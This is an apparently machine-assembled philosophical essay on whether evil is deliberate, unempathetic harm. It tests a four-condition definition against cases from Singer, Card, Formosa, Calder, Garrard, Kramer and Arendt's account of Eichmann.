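# Defining evil as deliberate, unempathetic harm, and whether evil has degrees

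## The definition and its four conditions

"Evil" is the strongest term of moral condemnation in ordinary English. People apply it to genocide, torture and serial murder, where even "very wrong" seems too weak. Philosophers have tried to work out what such acts have in common, and whether lesser wrongs share it.

Marcus Singer's *The Concept of Evil* (2004) counts the murder of James Byrd Jr. among the cases that are evil beyond reasonable doubt. In June 1998, near Jasper, Texas, Byrd's attackers chained him by the feet to the back of a truck and dragged him, still alive, for several miles along a rough road because he was black. Singer insists on starting from such cases because people also use the word "evil" loosely. Opponents of Presidents Roosevelt and Reagan, for example, called them evil mostly to express dislike.

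The Byrd murder closely fits a definition of evil as action that is (1) intelligent, (2) without empathy, (3) deliberate and (4) a cause of suffering. The agency condition requires that agents understand what they are doing and act on that understanding, but they need not be clever. Byrd's killers knew what dragging him behind a truck on a chain would do to his body. The empathy condition requires that the agent lack the fitting response to another's feelings, such as distress at their pain. A torturer who accurately perceives his victim's pain and uses that knowledge still meets this condition. The intention condition covers harm that the agent aims at or chooses as a means, but not harm that the agent merely expects. The suffering condition requires that someone suffer as a result, and its wording does not restrict the victims to human beings.

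No philosopher seems to have stated the definition in exactly this form. Singer comes nearest. He holds that an evil act causes immense suffering and that the agent does it deliberately, knowing what he is doing, and he reserves words like "monstrous" and "inhuman" for persons "totally lacking in empathy and sympathy". But he officially defines an evil action as one so horrendous that no ordinary decent person can conceive of doing it, which makes the test what others can imagine rather than the agent's state of mind. Other writers share only parts of the definition. In *Black hats and white hats again*, the mathematician David Mumford (2025) defines evil acts by a desire for control and power that lacks empathy. The logician Selmer Bringsjord, profiled in Scientific American's *Are You Evil?*, defines them by a planned wrong in the hope of considerable harm, and the philosopher Colin McGinn,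 in *The Uniformity of Evil*, by an intention to destroy the good. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, quoted by Big Think, would replace the word "evil" with "empathy erosion".

### Which sense of "evil"

The word "evil" covers far more than murders like Byrd's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Concept of Evil* (2013) separates a broad sense from a narrow one. In the broad sense, any bad state of affairs, wrongful act or character flaw is an evil, including a toothache or a harmless lie. Theologians mostly use this sense when they discuss the problem of evil, the puzzle of why an all-powerful and wholly good God would allow bad things to exist. The narrow sense includes only the morally worst acts, characters and events, and is the usual one in politics and law.

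Singer sets aside early several everyday phrases that belong to neither discussion. A root canal is a "necessary evil" only in the sense that it is unpleasant. A voter who picks "the lesser of two evils" need not think either candidate is evil. When the economist A. C. Pigou listed the misery and squalor of the poor among society's evils, he could have written "terrible wrongs" with the same meaning but less emphasis.

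Within the broad sense, philosophers also distinguish natural evil from moral evil. Moral evils result from the intentions or negligence of moral agents, beings whose acts can be right or wrong and who can be responsible for them, while natural evils, such as hurricanes, do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kinds and Origins of Evil* describes a case that includes both, in which a coachman who has just learned that he has terminal cancer beats his horse mercilessly. The tumour is a natural evil because nobody chose it. The cruelty and the horse's pain are moral evils because the man chose to strike. His illness may help to explain his temper, but that does not make the beating a natural evil, although a philosopher who thinks that natural causes determine even free choices could say that the cruelty has both origins.

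Evil in the narrow sense is a small part of moral evil. A lie and an injury caused by careless driving are both moral evils, but hardly anyone would class either with the Byrd murder.

Singer distinguishes evil acts from evil persons. He thinks that an evil act always reveals something about the agent's motives, but that one such act does not make someone an evil person, because that judgment must consider a whole life. The head of a crime syndicate, for example, may order men tortured and be kind to his mother. Some philosophers would also call someone an evil person who has never done anything evil, such as a cowardly sadist who longs to make others suffer but never dares to. Theorists disagree about which concept to define in terms of the other. Some define an evil act as the sort of act that an evil person performs. At least as many, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,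 define an evil person as someone who performs evil acts or is prone to them.

The four-part definition applies only to acts, and only to evil in the narrow sense, which excludes misfortunes such as toothaches. It leaves open what to call people who commit evil acts.

Philosophers took up the narrow sense late. Singer went through the standard treatises on ethics and found nothing about it in Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics*, while Hastings Rashdall, in *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907), used the word merely as the opposite of "good". The word had been declining in many European languages since the seventeenth century, as doctors, scientists and even theologians preferred more manageable terms such as harm, misfortune and pain. After the Second World War, those terms seemed inadequate to describe the Nazi death camps. The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued in 1951 that the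 camps were a new form of wrongdoing which existing moral concepts could not capture. Her work, and dissatisfaction with the older theories, led philosophers from the 1980s onwards to look for the exact conditions an act must meet to be evil. Evil-sceptics, however, think that "right" and "wrong" are sufficient.

### What each condition excludes

The easiest way to see what a condition contributes is to ask why a case that meets most of the other conditions isn't evil.

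An earthquake can cause enormous suffering, and it trivially meets the empathy condition because it feels nothing for its victims. It fails the definition because it has no agency and so cannot intend harm. Animals are a harder case, because a tiger hunts on purpose. While arguing that human drives are very close to those of other mammals, Mumford observes that nobody is ready to call sharks and tigers evil. McGinn's explanation in *A Theory of Evil* is that animals maim and kill, but not under the description "destroy the good", because they have no such concept. He allows that some primates may be exceptions.

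The word "intelligent" is too weak for the agency condition, because chimpanzees and four-year-olds are intelligent. Philosophers who write about evil agree that the agent must be morally responsible for the act, which is a stricter requirement. For the condition to exclude everything it should, "intelligent" has to mean something like "capable of moral responsibility".

The compassionate surgeon is the standard case for the empathy condition. She cuts out a tumour knowingly and on purpose, and her patient may be in pain for weeks. Under the four-part definition she is not an evildoer, because she cares about that pain. Singer reaches the same verdict for a different reason. He defines cruelty as deliberately inflicting pain on a creature when the pain is not for its benefit, and the operation is for the patient's benefit.

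His explanation is better. Suppose a second surgeon operates just as skilfully but feels nothing for the patient. The second operation would not be evil either, so compassion cannot be what made the first one innocent. The strict intention condition clears both surgeons, because neither aims at the patient's pain or uses it as a means. A looser condition, in which expecting pain is enough, would make the cold surgeon an evildoer, which is absurd. To show that empathy matters in its own right, a defender of the definition needs an example of someone who sets out to make another person suffer and is distressed by their pain while doing it.

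The intention condition excludes accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a case from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in which a man fires into some bushes, with no reason to think anyone is there, and hits a man hiding in them. The result is terrible, but the shooter has done nothing evil. If he had heard voices and fired anyway, he would be to blame, since ignorance excuses only those who are not responsible for it, but he still would not have aimed at anyone's suffering. The four-part definition is stricter here than most of its rivals. Even Singer, who says that nobody can do evil by accident, counts some reasonably foreseeable harm as evil.

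The last case is the harmless lie. A man on a train tells the stranger beside him that he used to play professional football. He deceives her on purpose and doesn't care about her feelings, but she forgets the conversation by the next station. The lie fails the suffering condition because nobody suffers. It also fails the intention condition, because harm is neither his aim nor his means. For the suffering condition to be the only one it fails, the lie would have to be spiteful and fail to hurt her, as when he falsely tells her that her new coat looks cheap, hoping to hurt her, and she laughs.

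### How to test the definition

Each of the four conditions, then, rules out some cases. For the definition to be correct, the conditions must also be necessary, so that every evil act meets all four, and jointly sufficient, so that every act that meets all four is evil. A single evil act that fails one of the conditions would show that the condition is not necessary, and a single act that meets all four without being evil would show that they are not sufficient.

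A simpler definition illustrates both tests. The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed that evil acts are wrong acts that give their doer pleasure. His critics replied with the example of a serial killer who tortures and kills without pleasure. The killer surely does evil, so pleasure is not necessary. They also gave the example of someone who enjoys telling a white lie. The lie is slightly wrong and gives pleasure, but it is not evil, so wrongness and pleasure together are not sufficient.

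The four-part definition also has trouble with sufficiency. For example, an office worker might send a nervous colleague an unkind message just before she gives a speech. He wants to upset her, is unmoved by her nerves, and makes her miserable for an hour. The message is mean and meets all four conditions, but it would be silly to call it evil in the narrow sense. A defender can fix this by requiring serious suffering, as most theorists of evil already do in some form.

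The definition has a second gap, which is harder to close by adjusting the amount. Suppose a judge sends a murderer to prison, wants him to suffer for his crime and feels no pity for him. The judge also meets all four conditions, yet many people think such a sentence can be just. Most philosophers assume that an evil act must at least be wrong, but none of the four conditions requires the act to be wrong or unjustified.

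The best-known test of whether evil requires suffering is the case of a man who tries to detonate a bomb in a room full of innocent people. The police stop him, and nobody suffers. Many would still call what he did evil, and if they are right, the suffering condition is not necessary. Bringsjord's definition also counts the attempt as evil, since it does not depend on whether the plan succeeds. The philosopher Todd Calder disagrees. He thinks the attempt is a sign of the bomber's evil character, and that people who call the attempt itself evil confuse the person with the act. But the bomber did act, and a court would convict him of the attempt whatever it thought of his character.

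## Whether evil must cause suffering

The suffering condition needs a threshold to exclude the office worker's unkind message. Philosophers disagree about where that threshold lies, and most measure harm rather than suffering.

### How much harm

The philosopher Claudia Card began with atrocities such as the Holocaust, the bombing of Hiroshima and the My Lai massacre because she thought nobody would dispute that they were evil. In *The Atrocity Paradigm* (2002), as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines an evil as a reasonably foreseeable harm that someone culpably inflicts, tolerates, aggravates or maintains. The harm must also deprive others of the basics of a tolerable life or a decent death, or seriously risk doing so. Card calls a life tolerable if it is at least minimally worth living from the standpoint of the being whose life it is. Severe pain can make a life intolerable,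 and so can a lack of food, clean water or human company.

Card deliberately left motive out of her theory so that it would focus on relieving victims' suffering rather than on understanding perpetrators. She explained in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *From bad to worse* (2001) that people can do wrong through negligence, recklessness or indifference, so the harm must be what separates evil from ordinary wrongdoing. A zealot, a swindler and a bored official can therefore all do evil. The agent's mind still matters to some extent, because Card's evildoers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, foresee the harm and have no moral justification for it. What they want is not worth the harm they inflict to get it.

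A definition of evil that leaves out motive can be too broad. In *A Conception of Evil*, Paul Formosa (2008) imagines Dave, who normally never drinks. On hearing that his closest friend has died, Dave gets very drunk, drives home and causes a crash that kills a family of five. The next day he is overcome with guilt. Under Card's definition he has done evil, since he culpably caused foreseeable deaths. Formosa thinks that what Dave did was very wrong but not evil, and most people would probably agree. The example shows that terrible harm is not sufficient for evil, but not whether it is necessary. The four-part definition already excludes Dave's act because it requires intention.

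A reviewer of Card's later book *Confronting Evils* (2010) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions instead whether anyone can judge a harm intolerable without knowing the reasons behind it. Madhusree Mukerjee blames the Bengal famine of 1943 on Churchill's contempt for Indians, while Joseph Lelyveld attributes it to a collision of wartime disasters. The reviewer thinks Mukerjee's account would make the famine indisputably evil, but is unsure that Lelyveld's describes something nobody should have to suffer. But on both accounts, starvation made the victims' lives equally unlivable. Mukerjee and Lelyveld disagree about culpability, which Card's definition covers in a separate clause.

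John Kekes requires the harm to be both serious and excessive. He counts harm as serious if it interferes with a person's functioning as a full agent, and as excessive if it goes far beyond what the evildoer needs to achieve his goal. For example, an attacker who could escape by knocking a man unconscious, but who also cuts off the man's limbs, does excessive harm.

Formosa originally held that evil requires a harm that ends or wrecks the victim's life, as murder and prolonged torture do. In *Evils, Wrongs and Dignity*, he dropped the word "life-wrecking" because many survivors would rightly deny that their lives are wrecked. He now requires "very significant harm", which includes death and anything that seriously damages a person's ability to run her own life for a significant period. His main example is rape. He cites a 1992 finding that close to half of women who have been raped suffer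 from post-traumatic stress disorder, whose symptoms include fear of going out alone, poor concentration and loss of self-respect.

These accounts differ on whether a man who sets out to destroy all of humanity by any means available is evil. Formosa points out that nothing this man does could be excessive in Kekes's sense, because his goal requires every death he can cause. Under Kekes's test, he would therefore not be evil, but under Card's and Formosa's he would. A test cannot be right if wanting to do more harm makes more harm excusable. Formosa solves this by treating excess as something that counts towards a judgment of evil but isn't required for it.

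### Death without pain

An act can be evil without causing suffering. Suppose a nurse kills thirty patients in their sleep with a painless injection, and none of them has a living relative. The killings are evil even though nobody suffers. Such killings spread fear when people hear of them, but that can't explain why these are evil, because nobody ever finds out.

Card, Kekes and Formosa avoid the problem by referring to harm rather than suffering. Even a painless death takes away the possibility of a tolerable life and ends a person's functioning as an agent. The suffering condition should therefore cover harm too.

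The change also allows for harm that the victim does not fully feel. Formosa describes how captors and abusers can control a victim so completely that she depends on them for comfort even as they humiliate her, and grows attached to them. A captive in that state may stop wanting to leave. Her distress on a given day would then be a poor guide to how much the captor has harmed her.

But "harm" can be defined too broadly. The philosopher Matthew Kramer thinks that a person can be harmed without ever knowing it, and even after death, by someone who takes pleasure in her agony. If every indignity counted as a serious harm, the condition would exclude very little. Measuring harm only by its effect on autonomy would exclude too much, because animals and infants have little or no autonomy to lose, yet they can suffer, as the coachman's horse does when it is beaten mercilessly. Formosa allows for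 such victims by treating loss of autonomy as only one kind of very significant harm, and a revised condition should likewise keep severe suffering as another.

### Attempts that fail

Changing "suffering" to "harm" does not help with the bomber whom the police stop, since he causes neither. Card's clause about serious risk might cover him, because he puts everyone in the room in danger. But if damp had ruined the explosive before he arrived, nobody would have been at risk, and what he did would seem just as evil.

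Stephen de Wijze's *Small-Scale Evil* (2017) quotes a broader formula from the philosopher Luke Russell, who thinks an evil act must either cause significant harm or be appropriately connected to it. An act is connected in this way if the agent intends the harm, or if the act would foreseeably have caused it by succeeding or having its typical effects.

An act's typical effects are a better test of whether it is evil than intention alone. A man who sticks pins into a doll, expecting to kill his neighbour, intends a death as much as someone who plants a bomb in a crowded room, yet few people would call the pin-sticking evil. Unlike sticking pins into a doll, planting such a bomb normally kills people, even though a bomb occasionally fails to go off.

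Formosa uses a similar idea for a different purpose. He imagines a torturer with a hundred victims, one of whom is so resilient that the torture does not wreck her life. He argues that the torturer did evil to her too, because such treatment would normally wreck a life. This reasoning could easily extend from harm that was lighter than usual to harm that never happened.

Calder would reject that step, since he treats the attempt as a sign of the bomber's evil character. His reply works less well for someone who does such a thing only once. Suppose that the bomber has led a decent life, plans the bombing during one week of rage, and is horrified at himself afterwards. On Calder's account, an evil person has a regular propensity to desire serious harm, and on Formosa's, an evil person repeatedly commits or intends evil acts. This bomber fits neither account, so it is doubtful that he is an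 evil person. But trying to blow up a room full of innocent people still seems evil, so in this case the judgment must be about the act.

### The secret onlooker

In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Alex enjoys watching Carol's extreme suffering. He did not cause it, and she never learns of his pleasure. Many people would call this evil.

Kramer agrees with them, although he believes all evil is connected to severe harm. He thinks such an onlooker's pleasure is connected to the torturer's harm in a repugnant way, and that the onlooker himself also harms the victim by using her agony as entertainment. He places the case among the lowest grades of evil. De Wijze finds the connection too weak. The victim's agony makes the onlooker's enjoyment possible, but so does her being nearby. De Wijze thinks people are horrified by the gloating, and a sadist who sits alone imagining tortures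 can gloat just as much. He concludes that both men do evil on a small scale.

De Wijze seems right about the source of the horror, but that makes the act itself less likely to be evil. If Beth watched Carol through the same window for the same ten minutes, appalled and unable to help, she would act toward Carol just as Alex does. They would differ only in what they feel and want. A vile motive can make a harmful act worse, but Alex's act is not harmful. As Calder replies, Alex's delight is evidence of a bad character.

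Alex would share responsibility for Carol's agony, however, if he could have phoned the police but kept quiet so that the torture would continue. Card's definition includes harm that people culpably tolerate, and Formosa's includes onlookers who are partly responsible for what they watch. In any case, the suffering condition has to cover letting harm happen, because a father can starve his child to death by not feeding her.

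### Small-scale evil

Eve Garrard, Adam Morton and de Wijze all argue that an act can be evil even if it does little or no harm. One of Garrard's examples is the schoolyard bully. Kramer replies that bullying does serious harm, which is surely true when it goes on for months. A single shove in a corridor does no serious harm, but hardly anyone would call it evil.

Geoffrey Scarre's example is someone who knocks the crutches out of a disabled old man's hands, leaving him shocked and bruised. Formosa replies that such a fall would normally do much worse damage, including broken bones and lost independence, so his theory can count the act as evil. He then imagines a version in which no one could expect anything worse than a bruise. The old man is sturdy, and the attacker is a bored teenager showing off to his friends. Formosa finds this nasty and stupid but not evil. Scarre's example may seem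 so convincing because he describes it briefly, and readers can imagine a more vicious attacker and a frailer victim.

Garrard also describes a tyrannical state that kills a boy and charges his parents for the bullet. She argues that the charge does far less harm than the killing but is still evil. Kramer attributes the evil of the charge to the boy's death, and says that if the bullet had missed, the charge would have been wrongful but not wicked. De Wijze thinks the charge would still be evil in that case, even if the parents knew their son was safe, because the state would be exploiting their love for him to show off its power. But much of the horror in the original story comes from making bereaved parents pay. If the boy is safe at home, the charge is cruel intimidation, and it is far from obvious that it belongs in the same moral category as the Byrd murder.

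In another of de Wijze's examples, a Nazi forces a religious Jew to spit or urinate on the Torah. The victim may have no physical injury. Formosa replies in his first paper that the humiliation could wreck the man's life by destroying his self-respect and his relationship with God. The example is therefore a good reason to count severe mental suffering as serious harm, but it does not show that evil can be harmless.

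De Wijze therefore invents cases that remove the harm more thoroughly. In one, an undertaker named Fred follows a dead man's secret instructions to cook parts of his body and serve them to the mourners in a stew. Nobody ever finds out. Fred delights in having tricked them, and de Wijze calls this evil. But the case may seem evil mainly because eating human flesh is taboo. Few people would call Fred an evildoer if he had secretly served beef to strict vegetarians with the same glee, even though he would have maliciously deceived them about something they cared about deeply.

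The last case has no victim. Bert tortures and "kills" his very lifelike robot, Sam, in a secret dungeon. Sam screams and bleeds like a human but is not conscious, and Bert knows this. He would torture a real person if he did not fear the consequences. De Wijze holds that Bert's malice makes the act evil and that harm affects only how great an evil is.

Bert also fails the intention condition, because he is only pretending to hurt someone. By contrast, a man who mistook Sam for a human being would be trying to torture a person and would fail only because of his mistake, much as the bomber fails because of the damp. Bert makes no such attempt, so Calder's reply that torturing Sam shows what Bert is like is persuasive. Robert Sparrow's *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020) likewise argues that people can show morally significant vices in how they treat robots. Someone who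 requires evil acts to involve harm can accept that.

In a note, de Wijze describes another version of Bert, suggested by Garrard. This Bert would never hurt a human being. He may even believe that what he does to the robot is evil, and struggle unsuccessfully against it. Calder could not easily call this Bert an evil person. But without the evil character, the act no longer seems clearly evil either. Bert now looks more like someone ashamed of a private fantasy. The bomber's attempt, by contrast, still seemed evil when his character was otherwise decent.

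If malice alone could make an act evil, even mildly insulting a bus driver out of malice, Russell's example, would be evil. De Wijze accepts that some cruel acts are immoral but not evil, and suggests that the kind or intensity of the agent's pleasure might make the difference, but he offers no way to measure either. The threshold for serious harm is also vague, but it is usually easier to tell serious harm from minor harm than to tell an evil pleasure from an ordinary spiteful one.

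### The revised condition

The revised condition can still be called the suffering condition, although it now covers other harms too. Its clause about death should apply only to persons, since otherwise a farmer who painlessly killed a hen would meet it. An act then meets the condition if it causes or allows the death of a person, severe suffering in any creature, or a lasting loss of a person's ability to run their own life, or if it is the kind of act that normally does so.

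## Whether evil must be deliberate

Suppose a factory owner pipes untreated waste into a river, and fifty people in a village downstream die painfully from drinking the water. The deaths easily meet the suffering condition. Whether the owner has done evil also depends on what he wanted and what he knew.

A man who pipes poisonous waste into a river may hate the villagers downstream and want them to suffer. He may have nothing against them but want their land, and use their suffering as a means, poisoning some of them so that the survivors will sell it cheaply. He may only want to avoid paying for a treatment plant. His chemist has told him that the waste will kill people, and he opens the pipe anyway, foreseeing the deaths but not aiming at them, and he would be pleased if the villagers somehow lived. Or he may never have wondered what was in the waste or who lived downstream.

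One way to tell intended harm from foreseen harm is to ask whether the owner's plan would have failed if the villagers had stayed healthy. The hateful owner would have been disappointed, and the land-grabbing owner would have needed another plan, but the cost-cutting owner would have saved just as much money. The intention condition covers only intended harm, so it includes the hateful and land-grabbing owners and excludes the cost-cutting and careless ones.

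Excluding the careless owner seems right, but excluding the cost-cutting owner is much harder to accept. He knew people would die and decided that saving them was too expensive. It would be strange to call the land-grabbing owner's act evil but not his, since both men chose money over the villagers' lives.

Criminal lawyers draw similar distinctions. Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, sets out a common ranking of mental states, from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge (being aware that one will cause harm or is very likely to), recklessness (believing there is a substantial risk of harm), and negligence (being unaware of a risk one should have noticed). The cost-cutting owner acts with knowledge, which ranks below purpose, though the gap can be small. Under the older law of murder, as Open Casebook's *Homicide* explains, knowing that an act would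 cause serious injury generally counted the same as intending the injury.

Many philosophers think the gap is larger in morality. They defend the principle of double effect, under which it can be right to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at it. The usual example is a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will also kill some people who live nearby. He may be justified if the raid would shorten a terrible war, but a pilot who bombs the houses to terrify the population is not. The principle also requires the good at stake to outweigh the side effect, however, and the price of a treatment plant does not outweigh fifty lives. So someone can accept double effect and still think the cost-cutting owner does evil.

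A condition that covers foreseen harm must exclude harm that the agent has a good enough reason to cause. Otherwise it would cover the justified operations of both the compassionate surgeon and her cold colleague.

### Singer's evil motive

Singer holds that an evil act must come from an evil motive, which he describes as the motive to do something horrendously wrong that causes immense suffering. This seems to require more than intention, since an intention is what someone sets out to do and a motive is why he does it. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister defines evil as intentional harm to other people. Singer objects that this definition does not distinguish an intentional act that causes harm from an act done in order to cause harm.

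Taken strictly, the requirement fits only the hateful owner. The land-grabbing owner acts from greed, which is an ordinary motive. So does the kidnapper in *A Conception of Evil*, who tortures hundreds of children to get ransom money from their parents. Formosa points out that everyone has felt greedy, but that the kidnapper's actions are surely evil. Singer can include both men only because he often treats "motive" and "intention" as the same thing. Both intend to cause immense suffering, even though they do it for money.

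Singer's paper supports conflicting judgments of the cost-cutting owner, who intends no suffering. He writes that a terrible act is not evil if the agent neither intended the harm nor could reasonably have foreseen it. Strictly, this only states when an act is not evil, but he would have no reason to mention foreseeable harm if evil always required intention. The remark also leaves room for evil without actual foresight, since the careless owner could reasonably have foreseen the deaths but didn't. Yet on the same page Singer denies that anyone can do evil through thoughtlessness, and he later says that a lie with terrible consequences is not evil unless the liar intended serious harm.

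Several of Singer's own examples involve no such intention. He says that greed produces evil and cites the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory fire of 1911, in which workers were trapped behind locked doors. An employer who locks the doors wants to keep his staff at their tables. He doesn't want them to burn, and a fire would ruin him. Singer also describes a man in Texas who kept two women chained in an apartment, one of them for nine months. The neighbours heard screaming all day and never called the police. Singer judges that if the neighbours were not evil, they were at least wicked, although they had nothing to gain from the women's pain.

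A phrase in Singer's explanation of evil motives best reconciles these remarks. He says it is enough to inflict harm deliberately for its own sake "or without caring". Someone who doesn't care whether people die has no desire for them to die, but lacks a motive that would have stopped him. This lets Singer count the cost-cutting owner as an evildoer, but it also means that evil no longer requires an evil motive in the ordinary sense.

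### Desiring harm for an unworthy goal

On Todd Calder's account, which he describes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, an evildoer must desire either significant harm to the victim or a state of affairs that is impossible without that harm, and must desire it for an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if the outcome in which the agent achieves it and the victim suffers the harm is no better than the outcome in which the agent does not achieve it and the victim is unharmed.

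For the land-grabbing owner, the comparison is between more land with fifty people dead and less land with fifty people alive, so his goal is plainly unworthy. The cold surgeon's patient can either have weeks of pain and recover, or avoid the pain and die of the tumour. The surgeon's goal is worthy, whatever she feels about the patient, so Calder gets the right result in her case too.

Whether the cost-cutting owner meets Calder's condition depends on what "inconsistent" means. The owner does not desire anyone's death, but he wants to put untreated waste into water that people drink, and they cannot drink it and stay healthy. He meets the condition if this practical impossibility is enough, but not if the inconsistency must be logical, because the idea of villagers surviving the poison is not contradictory. The practical reading gives the better verdict, but it makes the word "desire" misleading,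 because the owner only has to desire something he knows will cause the harm.

Comparing outcomes also has an awkward result when killing one person would save several. A doctor might kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five dying patients. One death is probably a better outcome than five, so the doctor's goal is not unworthy, and on Calder's account the killing is not evil. That conclusion might be acceptable if the doctor does this once, in desperation, but it is much less acceptable if he abducts a stranger from the street every week. Whether harm is justified must depend on more than the value of the outcomes. Formosa leaves the question to whichever theory of right and wrong turns out to be correct. This is less informative than Calder's test, but it avoids making the definition of evil depend on a disputed way of adding up lives.

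### Deafness to reasons

Eve Garrard thinks evil depends on the evildoer's failure to respond to a particular reason. Her account uses a case from the philosopher Peter Singer (not Marcus Singer), in which you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond. You could easily wade in and save her, but you would get your clothes muddy.

The child's need is so urgent that keeping your clothes clean is no reason at all to stay out, not even a small one that her life outweighs. Garrard calls this metaphysical silencing, where one consideration is so weighty that another stops being a reason. Psychological silencing occurs when a consideration completely fails to move a person. A good person who sees the child is not even tempted to think about his clothes. The child's need ought to silence the evildoer's concern for his clothes too, but her need doesn't move him at all, and he walks on to keep his clothes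 clean.

Garrard's account fits the cost-cutting owner well. He does not have to want anyone to die. It is enough that he gives the villagers' lives no weight when he considers the price of a treatment plant, even though the price should not have counted against their lives.

But complete silence is too much to require. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an objection that Luke Russell and Calder have both made. John sees the drowning child and feels a slight impulse to help, but he lets her drown because he would rather keep his clothes clean. Her need moved him a little, so it was not silent, and Garrard must say that he did no evil. It is hard to believe that such a weak impulse makes so much difference, since if anything it shows that John understood why he should have saved her.

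Garrard could reply that a reason counts as silenced when someone feels it far too weakly. That would deal with John's case, but it would also change her account. The evildoer would now give the reason much less weight than it deserves, rather than none at all. Many ordinary wrongdoers do the same, so she would need to say how little weight counts as silencing.

Formosa uses a torturer he calls Sade to raise a different problem. Sade knows that he should not torture people, feels the force of the prohibition, and enjoys torture partly because he is breaking it. Garrard might answer that the screams attract Sade and so do not count for him as a reason to stop. This fits a sadist who simply likes the sound of screaming. But Formosa's Sade would lose part of his thrill if the prohibition stopped mattering to him, so he still recognizes the reason not to torture and acts against it.

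### Kramer's list

Matthew Kramer, as quoted in *Small-Scale Evil*, holds that evil conduct comes from sadistic malice, heartlessness or extreme recklessness. It must also be connected to severe harm, and there must be no significant extenuating circumstances. The hateful owner is malicious, and the land-grabbing and cost-cutting owners are heartless. An owner who suspected that the waste was deadly and took the chance could be extremely reckless. The careless owner probably fits none of these categories, since he did not suspect the danger.

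Kramer does not apply the list to every selfish act. Adam Morton, who believes in small-scale evil, describes a professor who humiliates a student to save face during a lecture. De Wijze reports that Kramer finds the professor's retort cruel and deceitful but not evil, because it lacks the grotesque quality that provokes horror. So for Kramer, heartlessness must mean something much worse than hurting someone's feelings to protect one's pride.

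Formosa (2019), in *Different Substantive Conceptions of Evil Actions*, examines Kramer's theory in detail and calls it promising. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he objects that people also do evil out of anger or fear, and that any list of motives will be incomplete or arbitrary. Suppose a militia commander has everyone in a village shot because he fears that one of them will betray his men. He gets no pleasure from this, and he isn't reckless, because he knows exactly what will happen.

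Kramer can call the commander heartless. But if everyone who knowingly does enough unjustified harm is heartless, whether they act out of fear, greed or boredom, then "heartless" no longer describes a motive and means only that the person knew about the harm and went ahead. John Kekes has a similar difficulty. He requires malevolence, but as Formosa notes, Kekes's own examples of motives for evil include faith, honour and boredom.

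Even an intention to kill may not be enough to make an act evil. De Wijze describes someone who finds their spouse with a lover and kills them both in a fit of jealousy, which he considers very wrong but not evil. Formosa explains this judgment with Kant's idea that an act is less vicious when the temptation to do it is stronger. But this does not hold for every temptation, since a man with an overwhelming desire to torture children is not a better person for having it. Jealous rage seems to lessen the blame because the killer was provoked and had little time to think, and Kramer's clause about extenuating circumstances can allow for that. Motive therefore affects how severely people should judge an act, although evil requires no particular motive.

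### Eichmann and thoughtlessness

Adolf Eichmann, an SS officer, organised the transport of Jews from across Europe to the Nazi ghettos and death camps. Israel put him on trial in Jerusalem in 1961, and Hannah Arendt reported on the trial for *The New Yorker*. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she had written that the evil of the camps was not done for understandable reasons such as self-interest. But in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she described his character as commonplace. She wrote that "sheer thoughtlessness", which she distinguished from stupidity, made him a great criminal (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). She called this "the banality of evil".

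Arendt used the word "thoughtlessness" to mean that Eichmann did not think seriously about what it meant to send people to their deaths. He knew what would happen to the people on his trains, unlike the careless owner, who never noticed that he was doing any harm. If Arendt was right, Eichmann most resembled the cost-cutting owner, because he wanted to run an efficient transport operation and do well in his career, and he accepted the deaths that came with it.

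Formosa compares a bureaucrat of this kind with a guard who tortures and murders prisoners in a camp. The guard aims to make the prisoners suffer, while the bureaucrat aims to move as many people as possible, knows what awaits them, and doesn't let it trouble him. If they had all survived, he would still have done his job. Under the strict intention condition, Arendt's Eichmann therefore did not do evil, even though he helped to murder millions of people. This is a very good reason to reject that condition.

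Singer faces the same difficulty because he says nobody can do evil through thoughtlessness. He avoids it by adding that a knowing accessory to evil is also evil. He doubts that Eichmann's manner in court proved anything. Eichmann did not appear there covered in blood, and Singer wonders whether Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor who experimented on prisoners, might have seemed equally banal if he had been caught and tried.

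Historians have since cast serious doubt on Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. In *Eichmann: His Life and Crimes* (2004), David Cesarani argued that Eichmann became a willing and resourceful organiser of genocide after absorbing the SS view of Jews as an enemy, though he had not started out as a fanatical hater of Jews. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) drew on what he said and wrote in Argentina, where he hid after the war. In 1957 he recorded long conversations there with a circle of Nazi sympathisers around Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. He spoke proudly of his work and regretted that the Nazis had not killed more Jews. Stangneth concluded that Eichmann was largely playing a role when he appeared in the Jerusalem courtroom as a dull, obedient official.

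Neither performance is straightforward evidence, because Eichmann had every reason to seem harmless while on trial for his life in Jerusalem and had reasons to boast among admirers in Argentina. But a man who had never thought much about the genocide would hardly have spent months defending it, years after anyone could order him to. On the historians' account, he wanted the deaths, so he resembles the hateful owner more than the cost-cutting one. If they are right, he meets even the strict intention condition and is no longer an example of evil without evil motives.

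Arendt's general claim can still be true, because it does not depend on one man. Singer quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who says that the torturers of Argentina's military regime relied on many administrators to answer telephones, keep records and drive cars. Simon thinks that psychiatrists would probably have found these people normal. This is an informed guess, since he offers no measurements, but it is hard to see how a large system of murder could run if everyone in it had to be a sadist. The philosopher Peg Birmingham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, similarly reads Arendt as saying that totalitarian systems produce the thoughtlessness of people like Eichmann, and that this thoughtlessness accompanies the extreme evil Arendt had described earlier.

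Banal motives do not explain the leading organisers' actions, even if they explain the clerks'. It is also debatable whether the clerks do evil. Calder distinguishes evil action from complicity in it, and requires an evildoer to be close to the victim or the harm, whether physically, socially or through what he does. A typist who copies one list of names may be only complicit. An official who arranges the trains, decides how many people they will carry and chases up those who are missing is much closer to the killing, even if he never sees it. His acts would be evil even if he cared only about promotion.

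### Intended or knowingly accepted

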